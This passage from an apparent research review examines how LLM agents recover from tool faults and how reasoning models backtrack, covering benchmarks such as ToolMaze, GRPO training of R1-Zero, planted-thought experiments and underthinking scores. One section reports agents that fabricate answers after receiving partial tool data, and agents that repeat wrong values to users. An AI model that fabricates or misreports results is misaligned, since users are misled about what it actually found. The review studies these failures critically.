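| GLM-5.1 | 75.8% | 60.0% → 66.3% | 32.5% → 37.0% | 8.0% → 14.8% | 8.5% → 17.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 59.8% → 65.3% | 30.0% → 42.5% | 6.8% → 43.3% | 9.0% → 34.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.8% | 68.0% → 71.3% | 34.8% → 46.8% | 12.0% → 25.5% | 9.8% → 19.8% |

An agent can recover from a temporary explicit error just by calling the tool again. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost more than a third of its successes to these errors under the standard prompt and almost none after the warning. It could retry but often didn't without the warning, which fits the view that agents have abilities they seldom use. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did almost as well without the warning.

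The averages for permanent explicit errors combine very different results from ToolMaze's four levels of complexity, each of which has 100 tasks. When a single substitute could replace the broken tool, DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 68% of tasks, compared with 74% without a fault. When it had to switch to a different chain of tools, it completed 38%. It completed only 5% of the simplest tasks, which have a single chain of tools and no substitutes.

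That 5% is partly due to the instructions. To pass a task with no substitute, an agent must stop and report the problem, but the standard prompt tells it to complete every sub-task. When the prompt included the warning, which told agents to stop if a required step was impossible, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score on these tasks rose to 39%. An agent that continues to the next sub-task after a permanent failure fails the test, though some users might prefer it to continue.

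Silent faults did far more damage, and the warning helped only partly. In one task, an agent received a corrupted cryptocurrency price and used it directly to value a portfolio. A language model wrote the corrupted replies and was instructed to make the problem obvious to a human or AI reader. The instructions suggested errors such as a city temperature of −50°C, a negative price, or Tokyo's weather in answer to a question about Beijing.

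Zhu and colleagues also found that task success rose much faster with model size than recovery did. Across six open models, success on tasks without a planted fault rose by 17.85 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size, while recovery rose by 4.88 points. Six models are weak evidence for a trend, especially since they come from several developers and differ in much more than size.

ToolMaze's harness also introduced a silent error that was not planned. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) reports that models sometimes wrote several tool calls in one reply. The harness ran only the first but kept the whole reply in the history, so the models later treated the skipped calls as if they had run. This may have lowered some scores in every condition.

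### Lost successes and the recovery rate

The fall in task success and the recovery rate measure different things. On ToolMaze's 100 simplest tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 82 when no fault was planted and 74 when a tool returned a temporary explicit error. Its recovery rate was 89.13%, which corresponds to 82 of 92 runs. In the remaining eight of the 100 runs, the agent apparently never called the faulty tool.

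These tasks need every tool in the chain, so assume that a run fails if the agent never reaches the faulty tool or doesn't recover from the fault. If c is the share of recovered runs that go on to complete the task, then

74 = 92 × (82/92) × c

which gives c ≈ 90%. Without the fault, assuming that 92 runs again reached that tool, the agent completed 82 of them, or 89%. After a successful retry, the agent was therefore about as likely to finish as if nothing had happened. The damage came from the ten runs that didn't recover, about nine of which would otherwise have succeeded. That is close to the observed loss of eight.

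More generally, if a share m of runs meets the fault, the recovery rate is r and a share c₀ of those runs would have succeeded without it, the loss is roughly

m × (1 − r) × c₀

Planted faults may lower a weak agent's success rate slightly because the agent would have failed most of the tasks anyway. On ToolMaze's most complex tasks, Qwen3.6-27B's success rate fell only from 27% to 21% under temporary explicit errors, although it failed to recover from about a third of them.

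Small losses are also hard to measure. Zhu and colleagues report two fault-free results for each model, and these differ by up to 3.5 points, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro's measured overall loss of 1.75 points under temporary explicit errors may not be a real loss.

### Noticing a fault and recovering from it

ToolMaze scores whether an agent recovers but not whether it noticed the problem. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured noticing and recovery separately. He took 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a collection of tool-use tasks with simulated services such as a file system and a travel agency. In each run he planted at most one fault: a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter or a plausible wrong value. The wrong values kept the original format, but a number might be off by 20% to 60% or a list might be missing an item.

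The experiment used six models in three pairs, each pair made up of a model with reasoning and one without from the same family. A language model judged whether the agent had treated the tool's reply as a problem, based on the agent's next message. A run counted as recovered if it left the simulated services in exactly the same state as a fault-free run by the same model.

| Planted fault | Treated as a problem | Same final state | Extra steps |
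|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% | about 0 |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 0.53 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 1.47 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 1.85 |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% | 0.56 |

The first row is essential. Agents reported a problem in 26.8% of runs where the call had succeeded. If they would raise the same false alarms in runs with a wrong value, the share of wrong values that they really caught is lower than 58.8%:

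(58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8) ≈ 44%

The same correction gives about 88% for explicit errors. Two fault-free runs reached the same state only 63.3% of the time, so recovery rates of about 60% do not mean that agents failed to recover from 40% of faults. Only the missing tool clearly lowered the recovery rate.

The missing-tool result is hard to interpret. Kraishan says that tools work normally after the planted fault, but also that retrying cannot restore a missing tool. He chose the missing tool from each task's reference solution and, unlike Wang and colleagues, did not guarantee another way to finish the task. Some of these agents may have failed because they had no good option left.

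A wrong value barely changed the final state in Kraishan's benchmark, whereas silent faults turned most successes into failures in ToolMaze. The two benchmarks score different things. Kraishan altered only what the agent read, not the services themselves. An agent that repeats a wrong account balance to the user still counts as recovered, because the account itself hasn't changed. The 60.4% should therefore give little reassurance to an operator who cares about what the agent tells people. Zhu and colleagues corrupted the fields that later tools needed and required the agent to retry, take another route or stop.

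When agents accept bad data, they may build an answer on it. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) finds that most agents that made up an answer after receiving partial data never called the tool again. Agents that retried at least three times fabricated in 7.0% of cases and openly reported failure in 82.2%. The agents that retried were the ones that had noticed something was wrong, so retrying probably didn't cause the honesty.

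In Kraishan's experiment, reasoning models recovered about as often as their non-reasoning counterparts. They treated 9.3 percentage points fewer faults as problems, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. The experiment judged whether a model had noticed a problem by what it wrote, so a model that noticed one and didn't mention it would count as having missed it. This may undercount the problems reasoning models notice, because much of their reasoning is hidden. The results may not hold for reasoning models in general, since the experiment compared only three pairs of models and one of the models sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text.

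Noticing a fault was also a poor predictor of recovery, as in Rahman and colleagues' recorded runs. Agents recovered in 55.6% of runs where they noticed the fault and 55.7% where they didn't. That comparison combines different kinds of fault, including wrong values, which are easy to miss and nearly harmless by this measure, so they raise the recovery rate for unnoticed faults. Among runs with the same kind of fault, agents recovered more often when they noticed it, but the link weakened once Kraishan also accounted for which model was running.

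### Warnings and lists of other tools

Reminding agents to check for silent faults made little difference in one study but helped considerably in another. Kraishan added one line telling agents to check briefly after every call that the result was what they expected, and detection of wrong values went from 60.6% to 59.6%. In ToolMaze, a warning raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success under temporary silent faults from 6.8% to 43.3%. ToolMaze's more detailed warning, its more blatant corruptions, or the choice of models could explain the difference, since Kraishan tested his reminder only on Claude Haiku 4.5, with and without reasoning.

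In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) used a program to notice faults instead. The program looks for patterns in tool replies from fault-free runs, such as a price that is always positive or a returned city that always matches the requested one. When a later reply breaks one of these rules, the harness leaves the reply unchanged and appends a receipt that names the broken rule and lists tools the agent could use next. The agent can ignore the receipt.

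The rise in ToolMaze success mentioned earlier, from 10.9% to 28.1%, came from 80 of its harder tasks with silent faults. The list of tools was the important part of the receipt. A warning without the list did no better than no receipt. As long as the receipt included the list, a general caution worked as well as a precise description of the problem.

This weakens the idea that agents would recover from silent faults if they noticed them. A warning alone didn't improve success, which rose only when the agent also had a list of possible next moves. Wang and colleagues' agents had similar difficulty finding alternatives, and in Ray and Goyal's text games, nearly all the improvement came from giving agents the allowed commands. A receipt usually lists more than one option, so the agent still has to choose, but its search is much shorter.

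The benefit of receipts depends on the fault. On customer-service tasks from a shop simulation called τ-bench, receipts raised completion by 14.0 and 12.0 points for two models. The gain came from receipts about impossible order statuses, while receipts about totals that didn't add up had no measurable effect. Panthi and Abdelfattah also planted faults based on published accounts of real incidents. The program detected only 46% of faults outside the kinds of rule it had learned, and task completion for those faults did not change.

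An intervention can help only where the fault does damage. Woo and colleagues left the failed call and its error message in the history, then added a new user turn that repeated the error and advised what to do next. This raised success on ToolMaze's explicit errors by 14.2 points for small models and 10.5 points for larger ones, but had no measurable effect on Kraishan's tasks. Most of the faults Kraishan planted hardly changed the final state, so there was little room for improvement.

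### Faults in the model's output

In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) damaged the model to see what happens when the agent itself goes wrong. In each faulted run, they flipped two bits in one randomly chosen model weight, as a memory error might. The damage lasted for the whole run, while the tools and the environment worked normally.

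Researchers studied recovery on AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which agents use tools over several turns. Two kinds of error were easy to identify: malformed tool calls, where the agent's request doesn't fit the format the tool expects, and runaway output, where the model repeats a single token until it reaches its limit.

| Model | Faulted runs with malformed calls | Recovered | Faulted runs with runaway output | Recovered |
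|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11.0% | 24.4% | 11.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 61.4% | 25.9% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Granite4.1-30B | 2.3% | 3.3% | 4.8% | 0% |

A run counts as recovered if the agent went on to complete the user's task correctly. Rubey and colleagues saw agents recover from malformed calls in two ways. Some noticed that their intended change hadn't happened and issued a corrected call. Others compared the failed call with the tool's specification, found the mismatch and rewrote the call. In both cases the agent used information from outside its own output.

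The zeros for runaway output are weak evidence about the models. Runaway output contains no valid action, so AgentDojo treats it as a lack of progress and ends the run before the agent gets a second turn. Agents might sometimes recover if a harness cut off the output and prompted them again, although the damaged weight would still be there.

The 61.4% for Qwen3.8-27B is also suspicious, because one damaged weight among billions is unlikely to spoil tool calls in that many runs when the figure for a closely related model is 11.0%. Qwen3.8-27B probably writes many malformed calls in this harness even when undamaged. If so, its recovery rate mostly measures recovery from ordinary formatting mistakes, which would make it more relevant to undamaged agents.

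Faulted runs produced 38.0% more output on average across the three benchmarks, and Rubey and colleagues conclude from this that recovery takes a lot of extra output. But runs with runaway output account for 96.0% of the extra text, and on AgentDojo none of those runs recovered. The average therefore mostly reflects how much text this kind of failure produces, and it is little evidence of how much recovery adds.

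Some damaged models stayed fluent and made well-formed calls with the wrong content, such as a misread number or an unjustified change to a transaction. These errors look much more like an agent's everyday mistakes, but how often the models recover from them is unknown. Other researchers plant a wrong thought in the model's reasoning to test whether it corrects itself before acting.

### Starting from a failed run

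Researchers can also start an agent at a point where mistakes have already been made. Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) announced a test in which an agent takes over the environment and action history of a failed run and tries to complete the task. Letta, which develops long-lived agents, was concerned that mistakes left in the context could make an agent permanently worse.

The models' results when they started after an error differed markedly from their results with a fresh start. GPT-5 did relatively badly on terminal tasks with a fresh start and significantly better in recovery. An agent's score on an ordinary benchmark depends on both avoiding errors and fixing them. Starting every agent after the error removes most of the advantage of avoiding it, so a careless agent that is good at repairs should move up the ranking.

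The change in ranking could also come from the choice of tasks. Failed runs come from tasks that were hard for the model that produced them. A model with different strengths may find those tasks easy, and would then look good at recovery even if it discarded the failed work and started over. To rule this out, researchers need each model's score on the same tasks when it starts from scratch.

GPT-5 is now more than a year old, and the closest comparison among 2026 models is Hu and colleagues' test of computer-use agents. In that test, Claude Opus 4.8 completed most of the source tasks from a clean start but recovered far less often than GPT 5.5. But each agent had to recover from its own failures, so the models faced different errors and the results don't rank them fairly.

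An agent that starts from a failed run faces two obstacles, a damaged environment and a misleading history. *ContinuityBench* shows one way to separate them. It interrupts a task at a chosen point, then resumes it from the live environment and gives the agent one of three levels of information about the earlier steps, the lowest being none. It tests recovery from interruptions rather than errors, but researchers could apply the same design to failed runs. If an agent did well without the history and badly with it, the history would be the main obstacle.

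### How planted faults differ from an agent's own errors

An agent may find planted faults easier to handle than its own mistakes. The silent faults in ToolMaze had to be obvious, such as a negative price, whereas an agent that edits the wrong file usually gets back a sensible reply. Chen and colleagues also found that models were much more likely to reject a wrong claim in a tool's output than in their own reasoning. Recovery rates from faulty tool replies therefore probably overstate how often agents recover from their own errors.

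The timing of a fault also matters. The faults Kraishan planted mostly came early, at a median of step 3, with 42.1% at one of the first two steps. When a fault came early, the agent had little earlier work to repair and most of its 15 permitted calls left. Planted faults can also fall on steps the agent would have handled easily, whereas natural errors tend to occur where the task is hard for it.

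But a planted fault can also be unlike anything an agent would normally meet, such as a damaged weight or a working tool that reports the weather for the wrong continent. RETRACE has a similar weakness because it puts an agent's computer in an unrelated state before testing whether the agent can return. *GUI-RobustEval* (2026) addresses this problem by testing graphical-interface agents on the kinds of errors that agents themselves make.

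Even if the errors are realistic, giving every model the same failed runs means that most of them continue a record written by another model, with different habits and plans. They may be quicker to doubt this record than their own, as Tsui's models were with errors in a user's message, or they may struggle to follow what the earlier agent was trying to do. Hu and colleagues avoided this problem by restarting each agent from its own failed run.

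Even the comparison with fault-free runs can be biased. Some faults take effect only if the agent calls a particular tool. Kraishan's missing tools took effect in 71% of runs and his renamed parameters in 74%, and he left out the other runs. In the runs he kept, the agent had chosen the expected tool, so a larger share of them were probably going well. Comparing them with all the fault-free runs could make these faults look less harmful than they are. Keeping every run would avoid this bias, but the result would then include runs that the fault never affected.

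## Whether backtracking in reasoning models corrects errors

Partway through a solution, reasoning models often write "wait" or "let me check", then redo a step or start again. Many agents now run on such models, so this backtracking could help an agent drop a bad plan before acting on it.

A model can write "wait" without correcting an error. It may instead repeat the same step, confirm an answer that was already right or abandon a correct one. To find out whether backtracking helps, researchers have to examine how it affects the answer.

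### How training on final answers can reward a second look

The best-known case is R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). The researchers started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model that had only learned to predict text, and applied reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers and use of the required format. They gave the model no examples of good reasoning and did not score the reasoning itself.

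For each question, the model writes 16 responses. The training algorithm, called GRPO, compares each response's reward r with the rewards of the whole group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Every word in a response, including any "wait", has the same advantage as the whole response.

If 4 of the 16 responses are right and all have the correct format, each right response has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If six responses include a check and three of those six are right, the responses with a check have an average advantage of 0.58. The ten without a check, of which only one is right, average −0.35. Training therefore makes checking more likely, even without an instruction to check.

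In a single group this could be luck. Luck tends to cancel out over thousands of questions, so a phrase that keeps becoming more common has probably helped the model reach right answers, at least on the training problems. But the model must already write the phrase occasionally, because training can only reinforce what appears in its responses.

R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The researchers also counted ten words they associate with reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", and the count rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000.

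These counts are weaker evidence than they look. The list includes "but" and "however", which are common in text without any reflection. The responses also got longer during training. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found that R1-Zero's answers to 500 mathematics questions were about eight times as long as the base model's. If DeepSeek counted words per response, the reflective words may have increased no faster than response length. Longer responses can't explain why "wait" rose from almost nothing, but DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length around step 8,200, which may have contributed to the word's later surge.

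DeepSeek's example of an "aha moment" doesn't clearly show a correction either. The model is solving √(a − √(a + x)) = x and squares both sides twice. It then writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and starts again the same way, by squaring both sides. The algebra that *DeepSeek-R1* prints before the interruption is correct, though there may have been an error in the lines the extract leaves out.

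Liu and colleagues also suggest that GRPO itself may lengthen wrong answers. In the version they analyse, the algorithm divides each response's contribution by its length, so each word in a wrong response of 8,000 words receives one eighth of the penalty it would in a wrong response of 1,000 words. A model could therefore learn to write long, hesitant wrong answers even if the hesitation never helped. The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* does not show this division, so it is unclear how much the bias affected R1-Zero.

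### Reflection before reinforcement learning

Liu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3-Base on the 500 questions and found that it already wrote "aha" and "wait" before the reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero. In one answer about Pascal's Triangle, it wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again" and then gave a correct formula for the number of elements in the first n rows. Nearly all the base models they tested showed some reflection.

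Keywords alone don't reliably identify reflection. One response contained "check again" only because the model was trying values of k in turn. The researchers therefore counted a response as reflective only if both a keyword search and a language model classed it that way. They counted a question if at least one of eight responses qualified, so a model could score fairly well while reflecting only occasionally. However, reinforcement learning can amplify even occasional reflection.

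Models can also correct themselves without using phrases like "wait, wait". *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) describes a replication of DeepSeek's method in which the model learned to correct itself but did not adopt that style. Counting such phrases can therefore miss real corrections, as well as include cases where nothing is corrected.

Most written solutions contain little backtracking for a model to learn from. Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, point out that textbooks print finished proofs and leave out the search that led to them. Their example is the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad, which only a handful of the more than 600 contestants solved. The published solution takes a few sentences. Most contestants tried standard methods that failed, but there is little discussion online of why.

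### Why Qwen learned to backtrack and Llama did not

Reinforcement learning has little to amplify if a base model rarely backtracks. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* using Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, if the numbers are 25, 30, 3 and 4 and the target is 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

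Two small base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, went through the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning. Both started with low scores. Qwen began writing longer answers at around step 30 and finished at about 60% accuracy, while Llama reached only 30%.

The researchers looked for four behaviours in the models' answers: checking a result, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Before training, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B showed more of them than the small Llama but still rarely backtracked, so size alone did not make backtracking common.

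To test whether the behaviours caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues briefly trained the models on worked examples written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a step they call priming, and then repeated the reinforcement learning.

| What the priming examples contained | Result for Llama after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Backtracking, alone or with other behaviours | Large improvement, up to Qwen's level or above |
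| All four behaviours, but only wrong solutions | The same as with correct solutions |
| Empty reasoning, or meaningless filler of equal length | About 30–35%, similar to Llama without priming |

The filler shows that longer answers alone were not enough. The result with wrong solutions is more surprising, but it makes sense if the examples taught a procedure. An example that never reaches the solution can still teach a model to test a combination, reject it and try another. Reinforcement learning then favours the cases where the procedure works. When a model had been primed on all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and checking and weakened the other two.

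All five sets of examples that varied the behaviours included backtracking, so the experiment can't show whether checking or subgoals would have worked without it.

Countdown also suits backtracking unusually well. The model can tell whether an attempt has failed by checking whether it makes 32, and it loses nothing by trying again. Trying 30 + 25 first is part of the search and hardly an error. A model that learns to search this way may not have learned to notice mistakes in steps it believes are correct.

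The researchers also tried priming Llama with less specialised data. They trained one copy on mathematical web text rich in the four behaviours, and another on the same amount of text with few of them. After reinforcement learning on Countdown, the first copy performed about as well as Qwen, and the second improved little. Hu and colleagues similarly trained a computer-use agent on recovery runs, which made it notice its errors more often.

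### What the base model already contains

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked inside a model for the source of backtracking. They compared the base model Llama-3.1-8B with a version that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning text from R1. As a model processes text, it represents each word as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers subtracted the average activations across reasoning text from the average shortly before backtracking:

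v = mean(activations before backtracking) − mean(activations overall)

The result, v, is a direction in the space of activations. Adding v to the reasoning model's activations while it wrote made it produce many more backtracking words. It worked best when the researchers took it from text 8 to 13 tokens (words or parts of words) before the backtracking, usually around the start of the previous sentence. So something in the model seems to change before it writes "wait".

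A direction calculated from the base model's activations was about as effective at making the reasoning model backtrack as one calculated from the reasoning model's own activations. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 would mean they pointed the same way. But neither made the base model backtrack. Ward and colleagues conclude that the base model already represents something relevant and that reasoning training teaches the model to respond to it by backtracking.

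This qualifies the idea that models can recover but seldom do, because part of the mechanism was present but activating it was not enough to produce the behaviour. Ward's team counted only "wait" and "hmm", while Llama models more often write "think again". This may explain why the finding seems to conflict with that of Liu and colleagues, who found reflection in nearly all base models.

The evidence comes from a single reasoning model, and Ward and colleagues say they have found only part of the mechanism. The direction was often active when the model did not backtrack, and sometimes inactive when it did. Random noise also made the model write "wait" somewhat more often. The experiment measured only the words the model wrote, so it doesn't show whether the extra backtracking corrected any errors.

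### Whether changes of course raise accuracy

Several studies have compared answers with and without reflection, and most find little benefit. Liu and colleagues took questions on which R1-Zero sometimes reflected, sampled 100 responses to each, and compared the accuracy of the responses with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective responses were no more accurate than the others. That count includes any questions on which the two groups were equally accurate, so reflection may still have had a small advantage overall.

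*First Try Matters* (2025) reports that, across eight reasoning models, most reflections after the first candidate answer confirm it. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, although they were presumably more likely to need reflection on the hard ones.

The largest test, however, found that responses in which a model changed its approach partway through were generally less accurate. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) collected more than a million responses from three models at different stages of reinforcement learning. The tasks were mathematics problems, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles to free a car. GPT-4o marked the changes of approach, which occurred in about 6.31% of responses. They did not become more common or reliably more useful as training progressed.

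The researchers also looked for true "aha moments", which they define for a particular problem and stage of training. The model must have failed the problem at every earlier stage, it must rarely have changed course on it before, and it must now do better when it changes course:

P(correct | change of course) − P(correct) > δ

where δ is a chosen threshold. They found almost none. But accuracy on mathematics rose by only 4 to 8 points during training, so there were few newly solved problems on which an aha moment could occur. The models had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and at most 1,000 training steps. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 and hardly ever wrote "wait" early on. The steps are not equivalent, but these models may have stopped well short of the stage at which backtracking becomes useful.

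Lower accuracy after a change of course doesn't show that changing course hurts, because a model has more reason to do so when its solution is going badly. Here is an invented set of 1,000 attempts:

| Attempts | Number | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going well, no change of course | 900 | 720 | 80% |
| Going badly, no change of course | 40 | 2 | 5% |
| Going badly, change of course | 60 | 12 | 20% |

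Overall, the model is right in 20% of attempts where it changes course and about 77% of those where it doesn't, even though changing course makes a failing attempt four times as likely to succeed. Liu and colleagues compared responses to the same question, which removes differences in difficulty between questions. But one attempt at a question can still go worse than another, so their comparison can still make a helpful change of course look harmful.

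A better test is to make the model reconsider and see what happens. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro ran their models a second time with an added sentence that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." When the first response had shown high uncertainty, this raised accuracy on the mathematics problems by 8.41 points. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next words:

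H = −Σ p log p

Part of this gain could come from having a second attempt. An unusually uncertain response is often worse than the model's typical response to the same question, so another try would probably do better on average even without the added sentence. Still, the result fits Tsui's finding in *Self-Correction Bench* that adding "Wait" after an error led models to correct it. Reconsidering seems to help when something is wrong, but models don't reliably do it at those points without prompting.

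### Recovering from a planted thought

Another way to test recovery is to put a bad line of reasoning into the model's thinking and let it continue. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, did this on science, mathematics and programming questions with four kinds of thought:

| Kind of thought | Content | What the model must do to detect it |
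|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | Rambling with no facts about the question | Notice that it has no content |
| Irrelevant | Reasoning about an unrelated question | Compare its topic with the question |
| Misdirecting | Reasoning about a slightly altered question | Check the details against the question |
| Incorrect | Reasoning about the right question, with a wrong answer | Check the solution or solve the question again |

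The main tests used five models from DeepSeek's R1-Distill series, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek had trained these on reasoning text from R1. In the first test, the models judged whether a thought was helpful. They recognised most of the uninformative, irrelevant and misdirecting thoughts, and the larger models were nearly perfect on irrelevant ones. The models were bad at recognising incorrect thoughts, even though they could often solve the same questions from scratch.

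In the second test, the thought appeared at the start of the model's own thinking, and the model continued from there. Accuracy fell for every kind of thought, in the worst case by 92% of its original level. A model could recognise a thought as irrelevant when asked and still fail to drop it while working.

The two tests differ in their instructions as well as in whose thought it was. In the first, the instructions named the fault to look for, such as whether the thought had solved a different question. In the second, the model had no reason to suspect a fault, much like the unprompted agents in RETRACE. But a general instruction to find and correct mistakes hardly helped in the second test, changing accuracy by between −5 and +2 points.

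Larger models were not better at recovering from short irrelevant thoughts. When Yang and colleagues planted only the first tenth of an irrelevant thought, the smallest R1-Distill model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest, and two other model families showed a similar pattern. The larger models were more likely to carry on with the planted topic, perhaps because they are better at continuing whatever text they receive. With full-length irrelevant thoughts, size made little difference.

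The researchers read 30 successes and 30 failures from the 70-billion-parameter model in this short version. In 16 of the successes, the model recognised during its thinking that it was working on the wrong question. In nine, it returned to the right question only in the final response, after its thinking had ended, and in five it reached the right answer by chance. The model also reconsidered at least once in 29 of the 30 failures, but it checked a detail of the irrelevant reasoning and never checked whether it had the right question. This is strong evidence that a model can write "wait" and appear to correct itself without fixing the main error.

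Adding "But wait, let me think again" to the end of the thought worked better than the general instruction. Accuracy rose by 15 to 34 points for incorrect thoughts and full-length misdirecting ones, and by 2 to 13 points for the others. But the models still reached at most about half their normal accuracy on the two kinds that gained most.

Full-length thoughts of these two kinds usually end with a final answer, so the model may have treated the task as finished. The added sentence prompts it to continue, and it may then solve the question again without finding the mistake. That would explain the large gains on incorrect thoughts that it could rarely identify. This explanation doesn't apply to the short irrelevant thoughts, which stop long before an answer.

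These results come from open models that are now old, and one planted thought responds to a polynomial question by discussing photosynthesis, which a model would rarely do on its own. Stronger models may recover better. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost little accuracy when shown wrong solutions, though they were prompted to check.

### Backtracking without text

Some models reason without writing anything down. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied one with 3.5 billion parameters called Huginn-0125. It passes its internal state h through the same group of layers many times before it answers:

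hᵢ = R(hᵢ₋₁)

The developers trained the model with varying numbers of passes, so researchers can stop it after any pass and read the answer it would give. Cui and Ye did this for 30 passes on 260 four-option multiple-choice questions. They counted a reversal if the model favoured one answer for at least three passes in a row, later favoured another for at least three, and finally gave that second answer.

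The model reversed its answer in 32% of cases, usually abandoning a superficially attractive one. For example, when asked what starfish are, it first favoured "fish" and then switched to "echinoderm". Of the abandoned answers, 72% were the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. The new answer was right in 52% of reversals.

Cui and Ye also report 34% higher accuracy in cases with a reversal, but don't specify whether the difference is relative or in percentage points. It is probably relative. If accuracy is about 52% in cases with a reversal, a 34-point difference would put accuracy in the other cases at 18%, worse than guessing among four options. A relative difference would put it at about 39%, a gap of about 13 points.

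That gap is only a correlation, since the model may tend to reverse on questions it can answer. Researchers can read this model's answer before and after each reversal, which allows a better comparison between reversals that fix a wrong answer and those that spoil a right one. The published breakdown of abandoned answers covers only wrong options, and its shares total 100%. Either the model never abandoned a right answer, which would make reversals very valuable, or the breakdown leaves those cases out.

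The model also took 54% more passes to settle when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated. Its search therefore seems to respond to difficulty, unlike the written reflections in *First Try Matters*, which were more frequent on easy problems.

The result may not carry over to models that reason in text. In the model studied, each pass replaces the previous internal state, whereas a text model's abandoned attempt stays in the context and can influence what comes next. The study also covers only one small model and short multiple-choice questions.

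### From thoughts to actions

A model that abandons a line of reasoning loses some time and leaves some text behind, but it hasn't changed anything outside itself. If an agent has mistakenly sent an email or deleted a file, it has to revise its reasoning and also undo the action or work around its effects.

Suppose an agent realises that a plan is wrong with probability n, and can repair the consequences of acting on it with probability u. If it reconsiders before acting, its chance of recovery is n. If it reconsiders afterwards, its chance is

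n × u

If n is 60% and u is 50%, recovery falls from 60% to 30% once errors have consequences, even though the agent reconsiders just as often.

However, acting can also raise n, because an agent that runs a test may see it fail. Countdown offers similar feedback, since the model can check every attempt with simple arithmetic. Backtracking in thought should help an agent most when it can find the error by reasoning alone, for example when its plan contradicts the user's instructions. It should help much less when the agent is wrong about the contents of a file it hasn't opened.

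The evidence on agents is mixed. In Kraishan's study, reasoning models changed course more often after a fault but did not recover more often. In Hu and colleagues' study, agents often recognised a problem but did not fully repair it. Both results suggest that changing course is only part of recovery, but neither study directly compares a thought with an action.

Researchers could make a direct comparison by giving the same agent the same wrong belief at two points, just before the action that depends on it and just after. If the agent dropped the belief equally often but finished fewer tasks when it had already acted, the likely reason would be the difficulty of undoing the action. If it dropped the belief less often after acting, acting itself would seem to make the agent less willing to reconsider.

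## Changing course too often or too late

Researchers call it underthinking when a model abandons a sound line of reasoning before reaching an answer, and overthinking when it keeps reasoning after it should have answered or acted. Either could help explain why reflection often fails to improve an answer.

"Overthinking" has two meanings. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) measures it by the length of a model's reasoning on simple questions, where the extra text adds little or no accuracy. For an agent, it usually means reasoning about what the environment would do instead of taking an action and observing the result. This second kind matters more for recovery, because the agent misses feedback that could reveal its error.

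### A score for underthinking

*Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied how two open reasoning models, QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1, answer difficult mathematics and science questions. Another model split each response into "thoughts" wherever a phrase such as "alternatively" marked a real change of approach. On average, wrong answers contained 418% more changes of approach and 225% more tokens than right ones.

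A model may change approach often because it has no workable idea. To separate this from underthinking, the researchers asked two further models whether each thought could lead to the correct answer if carried through. They then scored the N wrong answers:

U = (1/N) × Σ (1 − tᵢ / Tᵢ)

Here Tᵢ is the total number of tokens in a wrong answer and tᵢ is the number up to the end of its first correct thought. A wrong answer with 5,000 tokens whose first correct thought ends at token 1,500 scores 1 − 1,500/5,000 = 0.7. A wrong answer scores zero if the model had no correct thought to abandon. A set of just these two answers would score 0.35.

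In one response, QwQ made a good start by recognising within 411 tokens that two equations described ellipses. It then spent about 7,270 more tokens on other approaches and finally guessed. The response scores 0.946, which is the share of its tokens that came after the good start.

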